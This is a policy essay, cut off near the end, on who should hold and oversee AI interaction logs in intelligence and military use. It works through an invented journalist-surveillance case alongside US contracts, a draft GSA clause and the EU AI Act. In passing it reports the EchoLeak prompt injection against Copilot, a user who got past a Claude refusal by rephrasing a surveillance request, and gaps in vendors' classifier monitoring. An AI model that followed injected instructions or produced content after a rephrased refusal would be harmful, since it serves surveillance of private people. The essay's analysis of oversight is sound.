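# Who should hold the logs when an AI model is used in sensitive state operations

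## What the logs contain and what it means to hold them

Intelligence services, armed forces and police have begun to use large language models. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. Such software can keep an interaction log, a record of who asked, what they asked, what the model answered, which tools it called, and when. Engineers use the log to find faults. For a court or a parliamentary committee, it may be the only detailed account of what a secret agency did with the model.

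The custodian of a log is whoever keeps it, and can therefore preserve it or lose it. The custodian could be the vendor (the company that develops or supplies the model) or the agency (the state body that uses it). The vendor and agency could also place the log in escrow with a neutral holder, who releases it only on agreed conditions, or give it to a third-party custodian, who is independent of both and can read it.

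### A test case

One invented case can be used to test every arrangement. A security agency is looking for the source of leaks from a ministry. In March its analysts open a counter-espionage case, number CE-0209, and under that number they use a vendor's model to build files on several journalists, covering whom they call, where they travel, and which officials probably talk to them. Supervisors approve the requests. That November, a court asks who ordered the files, what the model produced, whether the supervisors knew that the subjects were journalists, whether there was ever a real espionage case, and whether anyone has altered the records since.

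Governments already pursue journalists' contacts by older means. In November 2026, a US court held that the Trump administration's hunt for military leaks on LinkedIn could not extend to "a vast number of confidential sources" of unrelated journalists, according to Slashdot's *Court Says Trump Can't Use Leaks To Justify Spying On Journalists' LinkedIn* (2026), citing Ars Technica. The journalist Tim Burke is suing over a secret Justice Department search that covered months of emails, messages and files, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law*.

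### What one entry records

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system: inputs, outputs, exchanges with tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. An entry from CE-0209 might look like this (every value is invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:22 |
| User | Analyst 4471 |
| Model version | Vendor model 5.1, February build |
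| System prompt | Assist authorised counter-espionage work. Cite the documents used. |
| Prompt | CE-0209. Profile the reporter in the attached article: contacts, travel since January, likely sources in the ministry. |
| Retrieved documents | Two telephone records, one newspaper article |
| Tool calls | Search of border-crossing database by name; six results |
| Output | Four-page profile naming three officials as probable sources |
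| Classifier flag | "Targeting of journalist", score 0.81, not blocked |
| Tokens | 5,210 in, 1,874 out |

The system prompt is the standing instruction that goes to the model with every request. A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of misuse. It is part of the vendor's safety stack, the filters and monitoring that run around the model. Tokens are the word fragments vendors use to measure and bill for text.

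The retrieved documents matter because text inside them can steer the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a flaw called EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. The public advisories left out the material showing how and why the system complied. Suppose the analyst in CE-0209 tells the court that the model turned to the journalists by itself. The court can check that only if the log holds everything that went into the model. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the model's written reasoning, though they warn that it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

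Logs also need to record model versions carefully, because a system can pass a request to a different model from the one the user named. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied.

The user's identity is harder to establish from the logs. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a model call includes a conversation identifier but nothing that identifies the user. Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymised user identifiers, which is reasonable for working out why an AI agent went wrong, but an inquiry into abuse needs names. If analysts reach the model through the agency's own software, the vendor may see a single account for the whole agency, while the agency keeps the list that matches user identifiers to names, so neither party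 has the whole log to begin with.

The court wants evidence that an espionage case existed and a record of the supervisors' involvement, but the entry contains neither. It shows that the analyst typed "CE-0209", which is not evidence that there was such a case. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that organisations should record approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, beside the technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank reviews bad advice from its mortgage chatbot months after launch. They point out that in many real deployments the facts needed for such a review are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The supervisors' signatures in CE-0209 could easily be in a case-management system that has no link to the prompts.

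### Access logs and usage totals

The access log records who opened, copied, changed or deleted entries in the interaction log. If a supervisor deletes forty entries from the interaction log, the deletion shows up only in the access log. The access log adds little if the same supervisor can edit both.

Usage totals are counts of calls and tokens. The vendor's invoice for March would show that the agency used the model heavily, but not whether any of that use concerned journalists. The distinction matters because standard tools record counts by default and leave out the content. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts, but it leaves out prompts, outputs and the details of tool calls unless a developer switches them on, because they are sensitive and often large. Amazon's platform for running AI models, Bedrock, has a similar default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using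 CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, customers can collect full requests and responses, but the feature is off until they enable it, and the records go only to storage in the customer's own account. An agency could therefore truthfully say that it monitors its AI use and still have no prompts to show a judge.

Totals do have one use in an inquiry, which is to show gaps in the log. If the vendor billed 9,000 calls and the agency's log holds 8,960 entries, the court knows that forty are missing, but not what was in them.

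### Five powers

Holding a log involves five powers: deciding what it records, storing it, reading it, releasing it and deleting it. These powers can be divided among different people.

The first power over the logs is deciding what goes into them, and in the US government it rests largely with the agencies. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, sent them a memorandum titled *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. It says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and either circulate it or use it for official business. Text that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude retains only on its own systems has not necessarily reached the agency in the legal sense. The memorandum also mentions products that let individual users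 switch their audit trail on or off. A year earlier the Department of the Army (2025) had taken what looks like a stricter line, telling system owners to capture and manage the records that AI systems generate, expressly including prompts and AI-generated content. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies which create no records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. The objection seems right for CE-0209, because no later safeguard can recover a prompt that nobody recorded.

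Storing logs can be separated fairly easily from reading them. A custodian can keep encrypted files while someone else holds the key, or keep only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes but does not reveal it. In a milder version from ordinary engineering practice, OpenTelemetry suggests that live systems with sensitive data store prompts and outputs separately and leave only a pointer in the monitoring data, so that different access rules can apply to each. A technician checking for slow responses then does not need to see the names of suspects.

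The party that stores the logs may not be the one responsible for releasing them. Seattle's policy on generative AI, quoted by the local-government adviser MRSC, requires approved vendors to support the retrieval and export of all prompts and outputs. It also warns that records held by a vendor may be public records, open to anyone who asks. The city is responsible for disclosing these records even though the vendor holds them. Courts can also compel disclosure. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report on Americans whose private chatbot conversations came out in court, and on the stores of data that police and opposing litigants can now seek. A custodian who can read a log should expect demands to hand it over.

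Vendors' contracts set retention periods (how long a log lasts before the custodian deletes it), and public bodies have their own rules. Under the National Archives memorandum, agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but the schedules can be short. A record is "transitory" if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and does not need it for any legal or financial obligation. Staff can destroy a transitory record once they have no further use for it, and a record that only feeds into a later one as soon as the later one exists. Material that never became a record needs no schedule. If the agency in CE-0209 were American, it could argue that the March prompts were working material for the finished files. If that argument held, the agency could have deleted the prompts without breaking any rule, and the court in November would find only the files. The argument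 would fail if someone had already captured the log for an internal investigation, because the log would then be a record in its own right.

### Whom the log has to withstand

A rogue employee, such as an analyst who looks up a former partner, is the mildest threat. The rest of the agency wants to catch this person, so almost any log that the employee cannot edit is enough. CE-0209 is harder because the supervisors approved. When an agency's leaders are the abusers, they control the people who choose what to record, the administrators who store it and the lawyers who answer the court, so a log under the agency's sole control gives little protection.

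Keeping a copy outside the agency is the obvious remedy, but it creates new risks. If the vendor holds the copy, a vendor insider may read secret prompts out of curiosity, for money or from conviction. Wherever the copy is kept, it gives outside thieves another place to break into. A foreign state can both break in and recruit insiders, can spend years doing so, and may prefer to alter a few entries quietly rather than steal them. Measures that protect the logs from an agency's leadership tend to make them more vulnerable to thieves and spies, and much of the disagreement over custody is about which of these people to fear more.

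They would want the log because it is dangerous in itself. The agency misused the model against the journalists in March, and anyone who later reads or leaks the log could misuse that too. The entry above names three officials as probable sources, so whoever copies it gets those names without running a search. Losing the log of an entirely proper counter-espionage unit would be worse. A foreign service could learn from it which of its agents were under suspicion and, from the analysts' questions to the model, what the unit had not yet found out. Ezell and colleagues recommend including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask, which limits the exposure but still leaves a complete copy somewhere.

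An arrangement for holding logs therefore has to do well on both abuse resistance and accountability after an incident. Abuse resistance is how difficult the arrangement makes it to misuse the model or the log without anyone noticing. Accountability after an incident is whether an inquiry can later establish what happened, who did it and on whose authority. These goals can conflict. If the custodian deletes a log after a day, the log is hard to steal, but a court that needs it later can't use it.

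### Why logs may matter more with AI

Agencies kept files on people long before language models, but with a model fewer people have to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI can replace the staff who might have refused an order or reported it. Forethought, which published the paper, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse.

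The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. Without a model, the files in CE-0209 would have needed one person to pull the telephone records, another to go through the border data and a third to write it all up. Any of them could have refused, gone to a lawyer or testified in November. With a model, one analyst and a supervisor are enough, and only the log can preserve what the others would have remembered. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in text and leave records automatically. But somebody has to keep those records, and Forethought notes in the same article that contracts often require zero data retention, which means the vendor does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

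One reply is that someone still approves each request, and the approval is recorded. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) holds that a decision affecting a person's rights must come from the officer who has the statutory power to make it. The court in CE-0209 can summon the supervisors and show them their signatures. This is a good reply when an agency makes a few weighty decisions, such as whom to arrest, but it gets weaker as the number of decisions grows. The same work acknowledges that AI agents now act at a speed and volume that no accountable official can review act by act. A supervisor who clears two hundred requests a day, each with a case number and a one-line summary, can honestly testify to having approved counter-espionage work without knowing that the subjects were journalists. Supervisors also have their own conduct to defend, while the clerk who pulled the telephone records mostly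 did not.

The argument about lost witnesses is still largely a forecast. The South Korean commanders show that refusal can matter a great deal, not that it is common, and the Justice Department went through Burke's accounts even though people had to prepare and carry out that search. The case for keeping logs does not depend on the forecast, because a court can learn from a signature who gave authority but needs the prompt and the output to establish what the authority was for.

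## Who holds the logs in government AI deployments today

How much a vendor can see of its customers' use depends mainly on where the model runs. On servers the vendor operates, every prompt passes through the vendor's software, and the vendor can scan it, block it or keep a copy. A vendor can also give the model to the customer or a contractor to run inside a closed network, where the prompts never reach the vendor. The US Department of War (the name the Defense Department has used since a presidential order in 2025) has bought models both ways. It has spent most of 2026 fighting one of its suppliers over how much say a vendor should have.

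### Claude on classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through platforms that other companies run, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military used Claude on Maven to generate proposed targets in Iran.

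Once Claude is running on such a platform, Anthropic can see almost nothing of how it is used. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, says the company has no continuing access to the model, cannot operate classifiers or other monitoring, and lacks "direct visibility into how the model is being used". Anthropic had a motive for stressing this, because the Department was accusing it of keeping a back door, but the Department never rebutted the claim. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic cannot view the Department's prompts.

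According to the District Court, Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If the agency in CE-0209 had used Claude Gov, its log might well hold a high score for the March prompts, but Anthropic would not be able to see it.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei admitted that he did not know. Based on the facts in the California case, he could not have found out from Anthropic's own records.

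A vendor in that position can still ask, but the government may hold the question against it. At some point before the break, an Anthropic executive raised the use of Claude in a military operation with a company that supplies the Department's operational software. In the memorandum justifying its later blacklisting of Anthropic, the Department cited this as one sign of a "hostile posture". The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical, and Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

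### OpenAI's cloud arrangement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work in late February 2026, as the Department was breaking with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To enforce them, OpenAI serves the model only from the cloud, never on devices in the field, keeps full control of the safety stack, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

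The claim is plausible for some kinds of misuse and harder to assess for others. A classifier can read each prompt as it arrives without anyone keeping it afterwards, and that may be enough to catch a single blatant request. Noticing that two hundred innocuous requests about phone records and border crossings add up to a surveillance programme takes a stored history and someone with permission to read it. OpenAI's published account leaves out how long anyone keeps the prompts, in whose systems, whether the cleared staff can open them, and whom those staff may tell.

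The contract wording OpenAI has published allows "all lawful purposes". After a public backlash, the parties added a passage on March 2 that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

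Under these terms, in a case like CE-0209, OpenAI's classifier would process a request to profile a reporter, accompanied by a case number and the word "counter-espionage". The contract permits intelligence work that has a defined foreign-intelligence purpose, and OpenAI cannot check whether the case exists. If the classifier flagged the request, OpenAI would have grounds to ask the agency about it, and the agency's supervisors would answer that they had approved the work.

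### What the released contracts show

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account against the contract because the relevant part isn't public. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Department's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, has a section headed "System Oversight", which is the most likely place for terms on logs, audits or telemetry (automatic reports of use that software sends back to its maker). The government blacked out the whole section, so outsiders know that the parties agreed on something about oversight, but not who oversees whom.

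The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those firms have no oversight terms, because when The Intercept published in September, the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and still owed the other companies' equivalents.

The legible parts do show what information the vendors receive. All four companies agreed in 2025 that the Department may give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI, while they brief the Department on how their models perform, forecast risks and join tabletop exercises. OpenAI's February amendment also lets the company's engineers work inside combatant commands. So vendors may learn a lot about what the military wants from their models, and some of their staff may watch the military at work. But none of the terms that The Intercept quotes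 gives a vendor the record of what users typed.

Even the legible clauses in a released document may not be final. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a passage in the released papers asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Department now call it a draft that OpenAI rejected. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and no page in the release is marked as a draft.

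### Google, xAI and GenAI.mil

The Department also quickly signed Google and xAI for classified work, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight firms. It is not known how those agreements divide the logs between vendor and customer.

More people use GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Department planned it for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Department's top rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The rating concerns the security of the environment and does not determine whether Google or the Department keeps the prompts, or whether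 either can read them without the other.

Some AI use probably happens outside official systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's account of paying for Claude privately and doing at home in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. If any of that is government work, Anthropic has the log under its consumer terms and the Department has none.

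### The argument over a vendor's veto

The dispute with Anthropic was over limits on use, but both sides' arguments bear on who may see the logs. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Days later Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

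The Department's objection is serious because its officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected president for what the armed forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Department call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role, but a commander would understandably refuse to depend on such a call. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government at the D.C. Circuit, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

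These are arguments against letting a vendor block an operation, and reading a log afterwards does not block one. The risk scores in Claude Gov show that software can record without being able to intervene. The Department could therefore, in principle, let a vendor see the logs and still keep control of its operations. It might not want to, because it took an executive's question about one operation as hostile and has the ordinary security reason for keeping prompts away from outsiders.

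Anthropic relies on contract limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI can do with bulk data about Americans. In court, it stressed that its usage policy is only a contractual promise, which it cannot enforce technically. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic holds a veto, but it also means Anthropic would probably not find out if the Department broke the promise.

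OpenAI claims to have solved this problem with technical controls, and contrasts itself with labs that rely mainly on usage policies. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks neither company's contract can be relied on for this much. The legal form is part of the problem. Much of the reporting suggests that the military AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules and have only the dispute procedures the parties write into them. When the military gets a model through a company like Palantir, the model's developer may not be a party to the contract that governs its use.

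The wording of OpenAI's limits is another difficulty, because they refer to existing laws and policies. In the moment, the government is the first and often the only interpreter of those. The word "intentionally" in the March amendment narrows the ban further, because an analyst could gather information on Americans as a by-product of another task. The remedies also come late. Under ordinary procurement law, a contractor who objects usually has to keep performing and claim money afterwards. Ending the contract withdraws the technology only after the conduct has happened, and the Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

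Tillipman grants that OpenAI's safety stack could stop a prohibited use as it happens, which contract terms cannot do. But if the stack refuses a lawful use, the contract's permission for all lawful purposes conflicts with OpenAI's control of the stack, and it is unclear which prevails. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase Tillipman reads as covering technical guardrails too.

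Her argument that contracts are a poor way to prevent misuse is persuasive, but it is weaker on preserving evidence. People need logs only after the fact, so a slow remedy is less of a drawback. A clause requiring a named custodian to keep every prompt for two years would have helped the court in CE-0209 even if it had deterred no one in March. But Tillipman's point that a contract binds only the parties who sign it would still apply. The vendor and agency could quietly amend the clause, and the journalists would have no right to enforce it.

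### The litigation and the move off Claude

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, 2026, the District Court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

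On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. This concern applies even if Anthropic has no live connection to the model, because a vendor can train refusals into a model before delivering it. An earlier order from the same court, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted that the Department relies on the company for regular updates to Claude.

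The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect vendors who want to see logs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the relevant law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk of someone "manipulating" a system, and the majority read that word as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Department finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, so it has reason to read the ruling broadly. Still, access to prompts makes a vendor better able to enforce its terms, so a cautious company might now prefer not to inspect them.

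The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

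Meanwhile the Department has been replacing Claude. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The migration matters for any later inquiry into how the military used Claude in Iran. Anthropic never had the prompts, so the Department and its contractors hold whatever logs exist. They were under orders to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days. An order to remove software does not require deleting its logs, but logs are easy to lose once nobody needs the system that produced them.

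### Commercial defaults

Outside these special arrangements, a public body that buys access to a model usually starts from the vendor's commercial terms. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for software developers let the company keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though customers could apply for zero data retention. Microsoft similarly let approved Azure cloud customers opt out of having their prompts stored for abuse monitoring and reviewed by staff. Customers with confidential material have the most reason to apply for these exemptions, so vendors are likely to keep fewer records of the most sensitive work than of other work.

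Under zero data retention, a vendor can still run a classifier on text as the model processes it. But the vendor cannot return to that text later to compare this week's prompts with last month's, check whether a flag was a false alarm, or respond to a court.

The choice between these settings would have made no difference for CE-0209. The analyst sent the sample prompt on March 3, so a 30-day copy would have expired in early April, and the court did not ask until November. Retention periods this short suit a vendor that wants to catch ongoing abuse. Inquiries into state agencies tend to begin much later, after a leak, an election or a lawsuit, and by then the only surviving log will be one the agency chose to keep. An agency's audits of itself also have weaknesses.

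### The GSA's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has proposed to replace vendors' terms with its own. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause (552.239-7001) issued on March 6, would give the agency that buys the model control over nearly everything in the log. If the agency in CE-0209 had bought its model under this draft, the main provisions would have worked as follows.

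| Provision in the March draft | Effect in CE-0209 |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs, metadata and logs are "Government Data", which the government owns. | The agency owns the March log even if it sits on the vendor's servers. |
| Token counts and processing times are not Government Data if they reveal nothing about the use. | The vendor can keep its billing totals, which may expose gaps in the log. |
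| "Eyes off" handling: vendor staff may read the data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government can see each access. | A vendor employee who opens the journalists' files leaves a trace that the agency can see. |
| When the contract ends, the vendor deletes all Government Data and certifies this in writing, unless the government directs otherwise. | If the contract ends in September, the vendor's copy is gone before the court asks. |
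| After a security incident involving Government Data, the vendor preserves relevant logs for at least 90 days. | Nobody reports an incident in March, so the period never starts. If it had, it could have ended in June. |

This is sensible protection against a prying vendor. The draft also helps record-keeping by requiring vendors to supply tools for keeping detailed records and exporting whole conversation histories in open formats. The system would have to summarise its intermediate steps, note which model handled a request and why, and link to the material it retrieved. These records would help a court test an analyst's claim that the model turned to the journalists by itself. But the draft lets the agency decide whether to use the tools.

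A vendor probably could not monitor for misuse under these terms. The eyes-off rule restricts human review, so an automatic classifier would not break it. But a separate provision lets the vendor use Government Data only to perform the contract's specific requirements, to provide support and maintenance, and for any other purpose the contracting officer authorises in writing. Monitoring for misuse by the customer is not one of these permitted uses unless the customer adds it.

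If the classifier runs anyway as part of the service and flags the March prompts, the score would probably be Government Data too, because the definition includes metadata and derived data. The draft forbids the vendor to use such data to inform its "operations or other business decisions", and a decision to drop a customer looks very much like a business decision. The vendor also couldn't set the system to refuse, because the draft bars refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies.

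One possible workaround is that vendor staff may read data to respond to an incident. The draft borrows its definition of "incident" from federal information-security law, which covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies as well as break-ins, so a bold vendor could argue that unlawful surveillance of journalists is an incident. It would then have 72 hours to notify the contracting officer and file a report with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so the matter would reach someone outside the agency that committed the abuse. But the vendor would first need a lawful way to notice the problem, and most vendors would probably keep quiet rather than accuse their own customer based on a classifier score.

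The GSA published a revised text on June 17. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, a summary by the law firm Venable, describes a narrower clause. It would apply to GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for AI built into common products such as word processors. The licence would cover only the work defined in the contract or order, rather than "any lawful Government purpose". Contractors would have to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. Government data would still include the inputs and outputs. Venable lists no change to eyes-off handling, deletion or the 90-day rule, but its summary covers only highlights, so that wording may have changed. The GSA took comments until August 3, when the text was still a proposal.

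Even if finalized, the clause would not cover the most sensitive uses, because it applies to purchases made through the GSA, and the military has separate agreements with the AI companies on their own terms. The March draft also allows the parties to an order to revise the data-handling provisions by mutual consent. An agency could use this option to have its vendor watch for abuse, but one with something to hide would leave the default in place.

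### Legal duties to keep a log

Contracts of this kind settle who owns a log. Whether anyone must keep one depends on other laws, mainly federal records law in the United States, which does not cover every prompt. The GSA draft would widen that gap somewhat. If an agency never exports its prompts and its staff never treat them as records, the vendor deletes the last copy when the contract ends and certifies the deletion, and everyone involved could have followed the rules.

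The European Union's AI Act sets stricter written rules. Article 12 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

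Both duties apply only to logs under the party's control, so the Act does not specify who should hold them. The vendor may have to keep the log if it runs the system, but the duty falls mostly on the police if a force runs it on its own servers. A force that adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk task can also legally become the provider, and then it has both duties. Six months is longer than the commercial defaults, but it would not have been enough in CE-0209, where eight months passed between the prompts and the court's questions.

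The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many police uses.

Whatever the start date, much of the state falls outside the logging duties. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public or private body. If a European police force built the journalists' files while investigating the leaks as a crime, the duties could well apply, because profiling people in a criminal investigation is a listed high-risk use. They would not apply if a security service built the same files with the same model and called the work counter-espionage. A false case number could therefore help take the work outside the law that requires a log,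 as well as mislead a supervisor.

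## Logs held by the vendor

The main advantage of leaving the log with the vendor is that an agency's leaders can't order the vendor's staff to delete it, as they could their own staff. Vendors already search their customers' prompts to enforce their terms of use, and how they do this largely determines what a court could find in the vendor's logs months later.

### How a vendor finds misuse

The search on a vendor's own servers starts with classifiers. Anthropic runs them on what users type and on what Claude answers, before or after the answer goes out. When a score is high, the system may block the answer or only attach a flag, as it did for the score of 0.81 in CE-0209.

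Staff could never read all of this traffic, so Anthropic also uses software to condense it. One tool summarises single exchanges and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start from a short description of an account instead of thousands of prompts. Another, called Clio, groups similar conversations to reveal patterns. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators then read the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve detection. They also get leads from intelligence partners and public sources.

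Most records usually expire after 30 days. Under the retention terms Anthropic published in 2025, however, it could keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. The vendor's long-term archive therefore consists mostly of what its own software flagged. If the classifiers missed something in March, a court that requested the logs in November would probably get no record of it.

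### What only a vendor can see

A vendor can compare customers with one another, which no customer can do. The largest case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were copying Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Any one of these accounts might have looked like a busy programmer's if viewed alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from two other Chinese companies.

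The same report describes cases closer to CE-0209. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The units shared no code or staff, but both were using Claude to build tools for the same central case-management system, Arman. A subject's file in Arman held their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One of the units belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic could connect the two units because both happened to be its customers.

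A vendor may notice misuse without preventing it. A user linked to Chinese municipal security asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not perform uniformly. These failures matter less for an inquiry than they did for the ten citizens, because the vendor could still read the prompts afterwards and work out what the user had been doing.

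A vendor's logs also cover only what happens on its own servers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a platform for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic saw the design work and banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models in Mali, so the ban did not affect it and Anthropic has no record of whom it is used against. Users can also spread their work over several vendors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different models at different stages of an operation. Vendors can partly make up for this by sharing information. Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

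These reports don't show that vendors will police their government customers. The surveillance cases involve users tied to China, Iran and Mali, along with firms that sell surveillance for hire. Anthropic had little to lose by banning them, and it doesn't offer its services in China or Iran. It also chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell what it missed or whether it ever chose not to act against a valuable customer.

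### The Post Office and Fujitsu's audit data

The best-documented test of vendor custody involved an accounting system rather than AI. From about 2000, the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, which Fujitsu built and operated. Horizon had bugs that made money appear to be missing. The Post Office itself prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, for theft or false accounting. Fujitsu held an audit record of what each subpostmaster had done at the counter, down to the keystrokes.

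*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) quotes a 1999 contract requirement that nobody should be able to alter or delete the audit trail. But the Post Office could not search the trail itself and had to send Fujitsu a form called an audit record query. Fujitsu then extracted the data and posted it on a disc.

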